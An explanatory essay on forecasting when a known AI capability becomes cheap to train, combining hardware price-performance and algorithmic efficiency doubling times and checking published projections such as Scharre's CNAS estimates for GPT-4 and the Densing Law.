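# Forecasting when an AI capability becomes cheap to train from hardware and algorithmic trends

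## The question: when can a known capability be trained on a small budget?

Once an AI model has reached a certain level of performance, later developers can usually train another model that matches it for less money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give an example from image classification in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training a model to correctly label 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Costs fall because chips deliver more computation per dollar and researchers find training methods that reach the same result with less computation. Forecasters measure how fast each of these trends has moved and project them forward to estimate when a capability that only a rich company can train today will be affordable for a small firm or a single person.

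After somebody has trained a model with a given capability, at a cost that is known or can be guessed, the forecaster asks when somebody else could reproduce that capability for much less. This is easier than predicting when a new capability will first appear, because the forecaster already knows the capability is possible.

### Training runs and FLOP

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run repeatedly changes those numbers so that the model's predictions better fit a body of data. Developers of language models begin with pre-training on a large and varied collection of text, then refine the model with smaller steps such as fine-tuning, which is further training on data for a particular purpose.

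Training a model consists of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one basic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, cite estimates of 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for its successor, GPT-4. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. A slow chip can in principle finish the same training run as a fast one, but it takes longer.

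Researchers have found that a model's loss, its error on data not used in training, falls along a power law as computation, parameters and data grow together. Each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the loss by roughly the same proportion, so each further reduction of the same size takes more computation than the last. The pattern is regular enough that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from a curve fitted to smaller models. Forecasters can use these scaling laws to estimate how much computation is needed to reach a given loss, but the laws are much less precise at predicting what a model can do in practice.

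### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn FLOP into money with a short formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For the H800, an Nvidia chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2, one dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a run of GPT-3's size takes about 337,000 chip-hours and costs about $670,000. The cost falls to $360,000 at 35% and $1.50, and rises to $1.7 million at 15% and $3.00. Utilisation and rent will seldom both be at these extremes, but the starting point of a forecast can be off by a factor of nearly five before any trend is applied.

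Using those chip-hours on eight chips would also take almost five years. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, sees economic reasons to limit a run to about nine months, and finishing this one in that time would take around 50 chips. So a run can start on the date it becomes affordable, but the finished model may come most of a year later.

### Target, budget and costs

Before extrapolating, a forecaster has to define the capability as a level of performance on a stated test, such as 93% accuracy on ImageNet or a certain loss on a certain body of text. "As good as GPT-4" is too vague, because whether a model meets that standard depends on the test. Pilz and colleagues point to smaller language models that fell well short of GPT-4 on general tests but beat it in niches such as finance.

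To define "cheap", a forecaster has to specify an actor and a budget. Pilz and colleagues distinguish large investors, who spend heavily to push the frontier, from secondary actors, who can pay for serious training runs but do not try to lead. The third group is individuals, academics and small collaborations with very little to spend. Pilz and colleagues give no dollar figures for these groups, so a forecaster has to judge the budget of the actor in question, because hardware trends do not determine it.

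The answer also depends on which costs the budget includes. Pistillo and colleagues explain that estimates of training computation usually cover the final pre-training run and leave out earlier attempts and later refinements, partly because developers seldom report the rest. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research computation when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs made up only 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is 9.6%. The rest of the spending went to things like experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. These shares are rough. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without the Hailuo family of models, whose computation Denain and Wu had to guess.

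It is not obvious which figure to use when forecasting for a small budget. Someone who repeats a known result can skip much of the experimentation, since publications and rumours spread the ideas and the leading model's outputs can serve as training data. The final run should then be most of the cost, but the company accounts support this only weakly. Denain and Wu reasoned that developers behind the frontier should devote a larger share of their spending to final runs, which is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. However, both sell models that compete with current ones, rather than reproducing an old model at the lowest possible cost. Their ratios therefore probably overstate how much experimentation a pure imitator needs, though by how much is unknown.

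Staff and data costs also behave differently. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending separates computation from staff and other expenses, and better chips lower only the first of these. If a forecast includes salaries, the total cannot fall below them, however much hardware and algorithms improve. But leaving salaries out ignores the difficult engineering that large training runs require. Pilz and colleagues warn that access to a lot of computation does not guarantee a powerful model.

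### Growth factors and doubling times

Researchers report trends either as a growth factor, the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year, or as a doubling time. A growth factor of g corresponds to a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months, which is 7.6 months for g = 3. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the computation needed to reach a fixed target falls to a third each year, which means it halves every 7.6 months.

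At that pace, a cost falls tenfold in about 25 months. Lowering the budget threshold from $1 million to $100,000 therefore delays the forecast date by about two years. Counting all research computation in OpenAI's proportions, instead of the final run alone, multiplies the cost by about ten and adds about two more years. Two forecasts that assume the same trends may therefore disagree because they use different thresholds or count different computation.

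A doubling time is also an average over uneven progress. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) note that the gains in image classification came from separate inventions, including batch normalisation and residual connections, which changed how networks process data. Over a year or two, the actual cost can therefore be well above or below the smooth curve.

Pistillo and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, doubling every 5.2 to 6 months. This growth factor does not belong in the calculation, because it measures the growth in developers' use of computation and does not directly measure how much less is now needed to reach a fixed target.

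### The model of Pilz, Heim and Brown

Pilz and colleagues relate investment to performance in two steps. An investment of i dollars buys b = h(i) FLOP of computation, where h depends on price-performance, the number of FLOP one dollar buys. Training with that computation produces a model with performance p = a(b), where a depends on algorithmic efficiency. Together, these give p = a(h(i)). Both functions improve over time. Pilz and colleagues assume that there is always enough training data.

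We forecast cost by working backwards from a target p to the b that the best available method needs, and then calculating what b costs at current prices.

Suppose that chips deliver twice the FLOP per dollar, a new method halves the FLOP needed to reach the target, and the two gains do not overlap. A training run that used to cost $1 million now costs $250,000. More people can therefore afford the same performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The performance effect applies to a company that still spends $1 million. It gets what would earlier have cost $4 million, provided that the new method works as well in larger runs. The access effect can be measured directly in dollars, but the size of the performance effect depends on the scaling law. A fourfold gain in computation may improve performance only modestly.

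Together, the two effects imply an order in which actors gain a capability. Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that appears once performance passes some level. The large investor reaches it first, then the secondary actor, and eventually the individual, by which time the large investor is well ahead again. The curves in the paper are conceptual and have no measured slopes, so the model gives the order but not the dates. Estimating dates requires measured doubling times and a rule for combining them.

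The sequence rests on three simplifications that Pilz and colleagues later relax. First, the model holds each actor's spending constant, although AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Rising investment widens the leaders' advantage but does not change the date when a fixed budget is enough to train a given capability. Second, the model gives everyone the same access to new methods, which matters more for a forecast about small budgets. OpenAI published the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023, so the best methods now reach outsiders through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff who change employers. A forecast that uses the frontier's algorithmic progress will therefore be too early for anyone outside the frontier companies. Third, the model assumes that actors can use only models they have trained themselves.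 Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 in 2023, and anyone who downloads such a model avoids the cost of training it. The date when training becomes cheap is therefore at best the latest date by which people will have access to the capability.

The equations describe performance, which for Pilz and colleagues means a hard metric such as loss or accuracy. By capability they mean the problems a model can solve in the real world, which is harder to quantify. Performance improves smoothly, while capabilities such as three-digit addition can appear quite suddenly. ImageNet measures performance, because it tests the very task the model was trained for, whereas MMLU, a set of exam-style questions across many subjects, comes closer to measuring capability. Refinements after pre-training further loosen the link between the two. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which such refinements improved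 capabilities as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training would have, typically for a small fraction of the original cost. A forecast for a given loss can therefore be sound and still miss the date when a small budget is enough to train the capability people were worried about.

### Who needs the answer

Lawmakers who write computation thresholds into rules need this forecast. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At the rate in the example above, that much computation costs about $22 million. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, keeps this figure and requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, for reasons including "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

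Such a threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. As spending grows and chips improve, more models cross it, including models that are no longer remarkable, which is a reason to raise it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the capabilities that worried lawmakers with less compute than that, which is a reason to lower it.

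The set of models above a dollar threshold also changes as computation gets cheaper. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computation. At the same example rate, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $225 million, so a little more than one doubling of price-performance would have put a run of that size outside the bill, even though the model could do the same things.

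The question also matters to people who study the spread of dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattack or the design of biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to be the first to encounter most of these capabilities. Governments and developers can then prepare defences before careless or malicious actors acquire the capabilities, and a forecast of training cost is one way to estimate how long they have. The forecast helps only where cost was an obstacle in the first place. For example, Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structure, needed about 10²⁰ FLOP, which puts the cost of its final training run at a few hundred dollars at the example rate.

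## How separate doubling times are combined into a date

The cost of training a model to a fixed target is a fraction:

Cost = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per dollar

Training cost is the number of FLOP required divided by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Better training methods reduce the first number, and better chips raise the second. Denain and Wu's formula for rented chips is the same fraction, with FLOP per dollar calculated from peak speed, utilisation and rent. A forecaster who knows how fast both numbers are changing can work out when the cost will fit a budget.

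### The two formulas

Suppose that the FLOP needed for the target halve every T_algorithm months, while FLOP per dollar doubles every T_hardware months. After t months the run needs 2^(t/T_algorithm) times fewer FLOP, and each dollar buys 2^(t/T_hardware) times more of them. The cost falls by the product of these two factors. Multiplying powers of two means adding their exponents, so:

Cost after t months = starting cost ÷ 2^(t/T_hardware + t/T_algorithm)

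The cost has halved once when the exponent reaches 1. The time this takes is the combined halving time, T:

1/T = 1/T_hardware + 1/T_algorithm

Each term in this equation is a rate, the number of doublings per month. The rates add because the growth factors multiply.

The next step is to count how many halvings separate the starting cost from the budget threshold. That number is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, written log2, which is 3 for an eightfold gap and about 10 for a thousandfold gap. Each halving takes T months:

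Waiting time = T × log2(starting cost ÷ budget threshold)

For example, suppose a training run initially costs $1 million, the budget is $62,500, and both trends have a doubling time of 12 months. The cost must fall sixteenfold, which takes four halvings. Together, the trends halve the cost every 6 months, so the wait is two years. As a check, in two years the number of FLOP needed falls to a quarter and each dollar buys four times as many, which makes the run sixteen times cheaper.

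The formula uses the starting cost and the budget only as a ratio. Doubling the starting cost or halving the budget therefore delays the date by exactly T, however long the wait already was. An error in T is worse, because it repeats each time the cost halves.

### Why doubling times cannot be averaged or added

In the example, either trend alone would halve the cost every 12 months, so the two together must halve it in less than 12 months. Averaging the doubling times gives 12 months, which would mean that the second trend contributes nothing. Adding them gives 24 months, which would mean that better chips make the cost fall more slowly.

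Doubling times combine like the times two taps take to fill a bath. If each tap alone takes 12 minutes, both together take 6. The combined time is always shorter than the shorter of the two, but never less than half of it, which gives a quick way to catch mistakes in a forecast. A slow trend adds little to a fast one. If one trend halves the cost every 6 months and the other every 60, together they halve it about every 5.5 months.

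### The CNAS projection of 2024

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (March 2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security applied this method to GPT-4. He used Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4's final training run in 2022 cost $50 million. He assumed that hardware price-performance doubles every 25.2 months, a rate from Hobbhahn and colleagues, and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, a rate from a then-unpublished study by Ho and colleagues.

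These inputs give 1/25.2 + 1/8.4 = 1/6.3, so the combined halving time is 6.3 months. Each year, chips improve by a factor of 1.39 and algorithms by a factor of 2.69, for a combined factor of 3.74.

This example uses a budget of $50,000, which is within reach of a small company. Scharre doesn't use this threshold, but his figures are in 2022 dollars, so the budget must be too. The starting cost is 1,000 times the budget, so it has to halve 9.97 times, which takes about 63 months. Counting from 2022, the cost reaches $50,000 between spring 2027 and spring 2028, depending on the starting month.

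Over those 63 months, better algorithms halve the computation needed about 7.5 times, cutting it by a factor of 178, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.2 × 10²³. Better chips double FLOP per dollar about 2.5 times, raising it by a factor of 5.6, from 4.2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Dividing the computation needed by FLOP per dollar gives a final cost of $50,000. Algorithms account for three quarters of the halvings in cost, so the forecast depends far more on the algorithmic rate than on the hardware rate. The wait would be seven years if only algorithms improved and almost 21 if only chips did.

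Averaging or adding the two doubling times greatly overestimates the wait for a thousandfold drop in cost. Averaging them gives 16.8 months and a wait of 14 years, and adding them gives 33.6 months and a wait of 28 years, but algorithmic progress alone would take only seven years. Adding the yearly percentage reductions underestimates the wait. The price of a FLOP falls by 28% a year and the number of FLOP needed falls by 63%, which add up to 91%. But the second reduction applies only to the cost left after the first, so the total cost falls by 73% a year. At 91% a year, a thousandfold drop would take less than three years.

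Scharre writes that the cost of any given level of capability falls "roughly by a factor of 1,000" within five years. His inputs give a factor of 736, which would reduce the cost of training GPT-4 to $68,000 rather than $50,000. At that rate, a 1,000-fold reduction takes about five years and three months, so the rounding makes little difference to the date.

The starting cost is also uncertain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company spent $100 million on GPT-4, but this figure may include earlier experiments. Using it as the starting cost moves the date by only 6.3 months, or one halving time.

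### What Scharre projected

Scharre extended the method to future, more expensive models. He assumed that the cost of the most expensive training run would double every 9.7 months, and that the cost of matching each of these models would then fall at the combined rate. The last column of the table applies the 6.3-month halving time to his rounded starting costs.

| Model to match | Starting cost | Year of the imitation | Scharre's projection | At 6.3 months |
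|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | $50 million | 2024 | $4 million | $3.6 million |
| GPT-4, 2022 | $50 million | 2026 | $250,000 | $254,000 |
| Frontier model, 2026 | $1.5 billion | 2029 | $30 million | $29 million |
| Frontier model, 2026 | $1.5 billion | 2031 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Frontier model, 2028 | $10 billion | 2031 | $160 million | $190 million |
| Frontier model, 2028 | $10 billion | 2033 | $10 million | $14 million |

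The mismatch in the last two rows comes from rounding. Doubling every 9.7 months from $50 million gives about $8.6 billion for 2028, and that figure leads to $160 million three years later.

Scharre calls these numbers projections of current trends, not predictions. His argument about the spread of capabilities only requires the cost to fall to a level that somebody willing to release the model can afford, which can be above $50,000. He cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, which its developer released openly after training the first version for $600,000. In the GPT-4 projection, the cost falls to $600,000 after about 40 months, almost two years before it falls to $50,000.

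The cost of a fixed amount of computation falls more slowly than the cost of a fixed level of performance. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Scharre estimated that such a run would cost $155 million in 2024 and $30 million in 2029. Only the hardware trend contributes to this decline, because better algorithms don't change the price of 10²⁶ operations. Both trends reduce the cost of matching the 2024 model's performance, which Scharre projected would fall to about $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028. Applying the combined rate to a FLOP threshold, or the hardware rate alone to a capability, will therefore make a forecast wrong by years.

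Scharre also considers developers who cannot buy better chips because of export controls, such as US controls on sales to China. Their training costs fall only through algorithmic progress. He projects that this would reduce the cost of a GPT-4 equivalent from $50 million to $7 million by 2024, consistent with a halving time of 8.4 months.

Two of his later figures do not agree with it. He estimates that over four years the cost of matching the 2026 frontier falls from over $10 billion to around $50 million, and the cost of matching the 2028 frontier falls from $120 billion to $600 million. Both costs fall about 200-fold. Over four years, algorithms alone would reduce costs 52-fold, while algorithms and chips together would reduce them 197-fold. Scharre seems to have used the combined rate by mistake, which includes hardware gains that these developers don't get in the scenario. If costs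 halved every 8.4 months, the rate for algorithms alone, they would fall to roughly $200 million and $2.3 billion. His conclusion that export controls delay the spread of a capability by only a few years may still hold, but the delay is longer than those two figures imply.

### Models that add growth in spending

Some of the best-known forecasts in this field multiply three trends instead of two. The third is the amount of money that the largest developers spend on a training run. With spending included, the forecasts estimate when the richest developer will first be able to afford a target that nobody has reached, rather than when a capability will become cheap to train.

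The usual unit in such models is effective compute, which is the FLOP a developer uses multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since a base year. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency.

Scharre had no direct measurements of spending, so he inferred its growth by subtraction. The computation used in the largest training runs doubled every 7.0 months, or grew by 0.516 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Better chips accounted for 0.143 of that, and he attributed the remaining 0.373 to growth in spending, which gives the 9.7-month doubling time. Adding the rates for chips, spending and algorithms makes the effective compute of the largest run double every 3.8 months, so it grows a thousandfold in about 38 months. The cost of matching GPT-4 takes 63 months to fall by the same factor, because only better chips and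 algorithms reduce it.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", the earlier of the two main examples, forecasts when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra estimated the computation required from several comparisons with biology, such as the human brain. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a guide to the role of computation in her model, describes how the model estimates the computation available in a given year. It multiplies the computation a dollar buys by the largest sum anyone will spend and by the progress of algorithms.

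Cotra models FLOP per dollar, the computation needed for a given result, and spending as logistic curves, which change exponentially at first and then level off. FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold gain by 2100. The computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, with a total reduction of between tenfold and 100,000-fold. Spending can rise to 1% of the largest country's GDP, somewhat more than the United States devoted to the Manhattan or Apollo projects.

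If we leave out spending and the ceilings, Cotra's halving times of 30 months for hardware and 30 for algorithms combine to give a T of 15 months, so a thousandfold fall takes twelve and a half years instead of Scharre's five and a quarter. Most of the difference comes from the algorithmic rate. According to Scharre, Cotra chose a slower rate than had been measured on ImageNet because researchers get quick feedback on an established test, and she expected slower progress on new kinds of model. That argument is reasonable for a capability that doesn't exist yet, but it has less force for someone reproducing a known one, who has a finished model to compare against.

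The second example is the Direct Approach model, which Epoch AI published in 2023. It too concerns transformative AI, but it derives the computation required from a scaling law. Roughly, the model estimates how much training it would take before a human judge could no longer tell the AI's scientific writing from an expert's. The target counts as affordable in the first year in which:

Algorithmic gain × investment × FLOP per dollar > FLOP required

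Epoch AI draws values for all of these from probability distributions, runs the calculation many times and reports the share of runs in which the condition holds by a given year.

The algorithmic gain and investment each have a ceiling. If v is the value that plain exponential growth would give and l is the ceiling, the model uses l × (1 − e^(−v/l)). While v is far below the ceiling, the result is almost exactly v. When v equals l, the result is 63% of l, and it then approaches l without exceeding it. For investment, the ceiling is a share of gross world product, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46%. With Epoch AI's figure of $117 trillion for gross world product in 2023, that interval is $16 billion to $1.7 trillion.

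Chip trends measure FLOP per second for each dollar of purchase price, so converting them to total FLOP per dollar requires an assumption about how long a chip will be used. Epoch AI assumes that a top chip costs $5,000 and stays in use for 1.2 ÷ (r + 0.1) years, where r is the yearly growth in chip speed. At 30% growth, owners replace a chip after three years. If chip speeds stopped growing, they would keep it for twelve, so each dollar would buy more computation. The resulting figure for 2023 is 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, close to what Scharre's inputs give for GPT-4.

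In the early 2024 version, the default settings gave transformative AI a 57% chance of arriving by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI warned readers not to take these numbers as its authors' overall view. The numbers also don't show when a small budget will be enough to train a given capability. The model can estimate that date if investment is fixed at the budget threshold instead of growing, and the required FLOP are set to those of a known model. The inequality then becomes the two-trend formula with limits on growth. This version is arguably better than the plain formula for waits of a decade or more, when those limits start to matter.

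### The 88-day doubling of the Densing Law

In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues report a much faster combined rate. They studied how many parameters a language model needs for a given performance. They trained a series of small reference models and fitted curves that predict test scores from model size. They then used the curves to estimate the effective size of other models, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same scores. Capability density is the effective size divided by the actual size. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

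Xiao and colleagues calculated this density for 29 openly released models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density on record doubled about every 3.3 months after February 2023. They combined this rate with the 2.1-year doubling time for chip price-performance that Scharre also used, and concluded that the effective size of the largest model a chip of fixed price can run doubles every 88 days.

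The calculation adds the reciprocals of the two doubling times to get the reciprocal of the combined one. The paper's highlights give a rounded growth coefficient of 0.007 a day, which means a doubling time of 99 days. With 767 days for chips, the combined doubling time is 88 days, because 1/99 + 1/767 is about 1/88. Elsewhere the paper gives a coefficient of 0.0073 and a doubling time of 95 days, which would make the combined figure 84 or 85 days.

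This applies to running a finished model, so it would be a mistake to use it as a halving time for training costs. The computation in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. A model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the tokens is therefore much cheaper to run but costs about as much to train. Density counts only the parameters, and Xiao and colleagues attribute its rise largely to more and better training data. Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023, learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 from 15 trillion.

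Putting 88 days into the date formula without accounting for this would give a thousandfold fall in cost in 2.4 years. The cost of training GPT-4 would then have fallen to $50,000 by mid-2025 at the latest, two to three years before the date that Scharre's inputs give.

### What the method takes for granted

The arithmetic is exact, so any error in the date comes from the inputs or from one of five premises.

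1. Every improvement counts once. Scharre's 7.0-month doubling of training computation already includes the effect of better chips. If a forecaster combined it with the 25.2-month hardware trend, the chips would count twice. The same thing happens when the algorithmic rate comes from falling dollar costs instead of falling FLOP, because cheaper chips have already lowered those costs.

2. The two factors multiply. A method that halves the FLOP needed has to do so on the new chips as well as the old ones, and it must not slow them down. If the method also halves utilisation, the run takes just as long as before and costs the same.

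3. Both rates hold at the size of the run in question. In the GPT-4 example the run shrinks from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.2 × 10²³. Researchers may have measured the algorithmic rate on runs of a very different size, and a method that saves a great deal in large runs may save little in small ones.

4. The target stays the same. The cheap model at the end has to reach the level of the expensive one at the start, on the same test. Scharre describes Llama 2 as "roughly comparable" to GPT-3.5, which is good enough for a general argument about how fast capabilities spread but too loose for a date.

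5. Both rates stay constant for the whole wait. Scharre cites a physical analysis by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu that has chips ceasing to improve at some point between 2027 and 2035, and he notes that leading companies have begun to withhold their methods. The trends may also affect each other. If computation grows more slowly, researchers might put more effort into algorithms, or they might make less progress because they can run fewer large experiments. A forecaster who expects a rate to change can drop the single value of T and add up the halvings year by year until they reach the required number. Extending a constant rate too far soon gives absurd results. In 2022, Lohn and Musser calculated that if computation kept doubling every 3.4 months, a single training run would cost more than the entire US gross domestic product by June 2026 or May 2027. They concluded that the trend could not last.

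## Hardware price-performance: how much computing a dollar buys

The GPT-4 example used a hardware doubling time of 25.2 months. That rate comes from manufacturers' peak speeds and the prices of chips, but a small developer pays for the operations a chip actually completes, at whatever the chip costs to use that month. For a training forecast, price-performance is:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation ÷ cost per second

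For a rented chip, this is Denain and Wu's formula rearranged. For a chip the developer owns, the cost per second is the purchase price divided by the chip's service life in seconds, plus running costs. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) left out running costs and assumed a utilisation of 35% and a life of two years. The H100, the Nvidia chip behind much recent AI training, has a peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a price of about $30,000. On those assumptions it costs $1.71 an hour, and one dollar buys 7.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

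Many charts, including Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), show only peak FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price. This measure grows at the same rate as FLOP per dollar as long as utilisation and the chip's life stay constant. Keeping an H100 for six years instead of two would triple its FLOP per dollar without any technical progress.

An owner also pays for the hours when a chip sits idle. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) models a $285,000 server with eight chips, including finance, networking and hosting. Each hour of use costs $1.90 per chip if the chips are busy 90% of the time, but $3.40 if they are busy half the time. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) puts the cost of owning an H100 at $1.89 an hour, close to a marketplace rent of $1.87, but assumes the chip runs around the clock. Renting is usually cheaper for someone who wants to train a single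 model.

### The measured rates

Most of these studies concern graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built for computer graphics and now sold for AI. The table gives doubling times for peak speed per dollar, with intervals where the studies report them.

| Estimate | Chips | Number format | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) |
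| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 of these used in AI research | 32-bit | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 leading GPUs | 32-bit | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips | 32-bit | 2.1 (1.6–2.9) |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs, with servers | Not comparable | 2.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 2.5 |
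| Epoch AI, newest | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025, by spending | Adjusted for bits | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) |

The 2022 intervals are 95% intervals, and the others are 90% intervals. Scharre's figure of 25.2 months comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which gives it as 2.1 years. A year earlier, Epoch AI had found nearly the same rate for chips used in AI research but warned against relying on it, because laboratories had been moving to better chips over time, which made hardware seem to improve faster than it did. Epoch AI preferred a figure of about 2.5 years.

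*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the 1.3x annual rate that many forecasts now use. In the underlying data, Epoch AI calculates the price of each GPU as one-eighth of the inflation-adjusted price of an eight-GPU server.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that performance per dollar grew 41% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31% in 32-bit, without adjusting prices for inflation. They could not find a usable release price for about a third of their chips. For the best chip of each year, growth was two to three percentage points slower, because the prices of those chips rose 23% a year, against 15% for the whole range. Using only the leading chips slightly understates the rate of progress for a developer who can choose cheaper ones.

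Epoch AI's newest estimate is that performance per dollar grows 49% a year, with an interval of 36% to 66%. *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that figure in November 2026. The earlier studies counted each chip model once, regardless of sales. For the new estimate, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, so the result jumps when buyers move to a new generation. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100.

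Three years of data with one such jump don't support a long forecast well. Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling the twelve quarters, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the next generation of chips improves less. The estimate also values Google's and Amazon's own chips at close to what those companies pay to have them made. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but outside customers also pay the cloud provider's margin.

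A longer comparison gives the 49% figure some support. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 from 2016, which is also 49% a year over nine years. However, these are only two chips, and Nvidia introduced specialised units for AI arithmetic between their releases.

The choice of hardware rate shifts the date by only a few months in the GPT-4 example, because algorithmic progress accounts for most of the fall in cost. With Scharre's algorithmic rate, a thousandfold fall takes 66 months if price-performance grows 1.3x a year and 60 months if it grows 1.49x, compared with Scharre's own figure of 63 months.

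### Number formats and one-off gains

A chip can store a number in 32 bits (binary digits) or, less precisely, in 16, 8 or even 4. Shorter numbers use less memory and let designers fit more arithmetic units onto the same area of silicon. AI chips also have tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. In its 2023 hardware study, Epoch AI found that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores was on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, and 8-bit arithmetic about 13 times as fast. On the H100, the factors were 15 and 30.

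Developers get the gain from each switch to a new number format only once. Suppose chips improve by 30% a year in any given format, and over ten years developers also move from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores, which speeds up training eightfold. The total gain is 110-fold, an average of 60% a year. Projecting that rate over the next decade assumes another eightfold gain from new formats. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, that gain would require training with 2-bit numbers. One further halving leaves a single bit, and the loss of precision may keep the model from reaching its target well before that point.

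Del Sozzo and colleagues make this objection to "Huang's law", a claim of much faster GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive. That claim compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, which gives nearly double the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found. But their 41% has a milder version of the same problem. Hardware support for 16-bit numbers and then tensor cores raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold after 2016, and for older chips the study uses the 32-bit speed. Spread over the 18 years of data, a tenfold step accounts for about 14% a year. Removing it would leave an underlying rate of around 24%, though this correction is rough. Del Sozzo and colleagues include the step because buyers did get the extra speed, which is right for a history of chips, but they doubt that the trends will continue at the same rates.

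Epoch AI's newest figure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. This removes most of the problem, but some of it can remain. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic, so its 4-bit score is still about 55% higher after the adjustment. A developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits gets none of that gain.

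It is safer to measure the trend within one number format and account for any expected switch separately. If the original model was trained in 16-bit and an imitator can reach the same target in 8-bit at twice the speed, the switch halves the cost once and makes the date earlier by one combined halving time, which is 6.3 months in the GPT-4 example.

### Memory, servers and networks

A chip needs a server to train a model, and larger runs also need fast connections between servers. Epoch AI's newest series covers only the card or module, with a 2023 price of $30,000 for an H100. The server in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* costs $400,000 for eight chips, or $50,000 per chip. Leaving out the rest of the server therefore understates the starting cost, but it changes the growth rate only if the price of those other parts changes at a different rate from the chip's.

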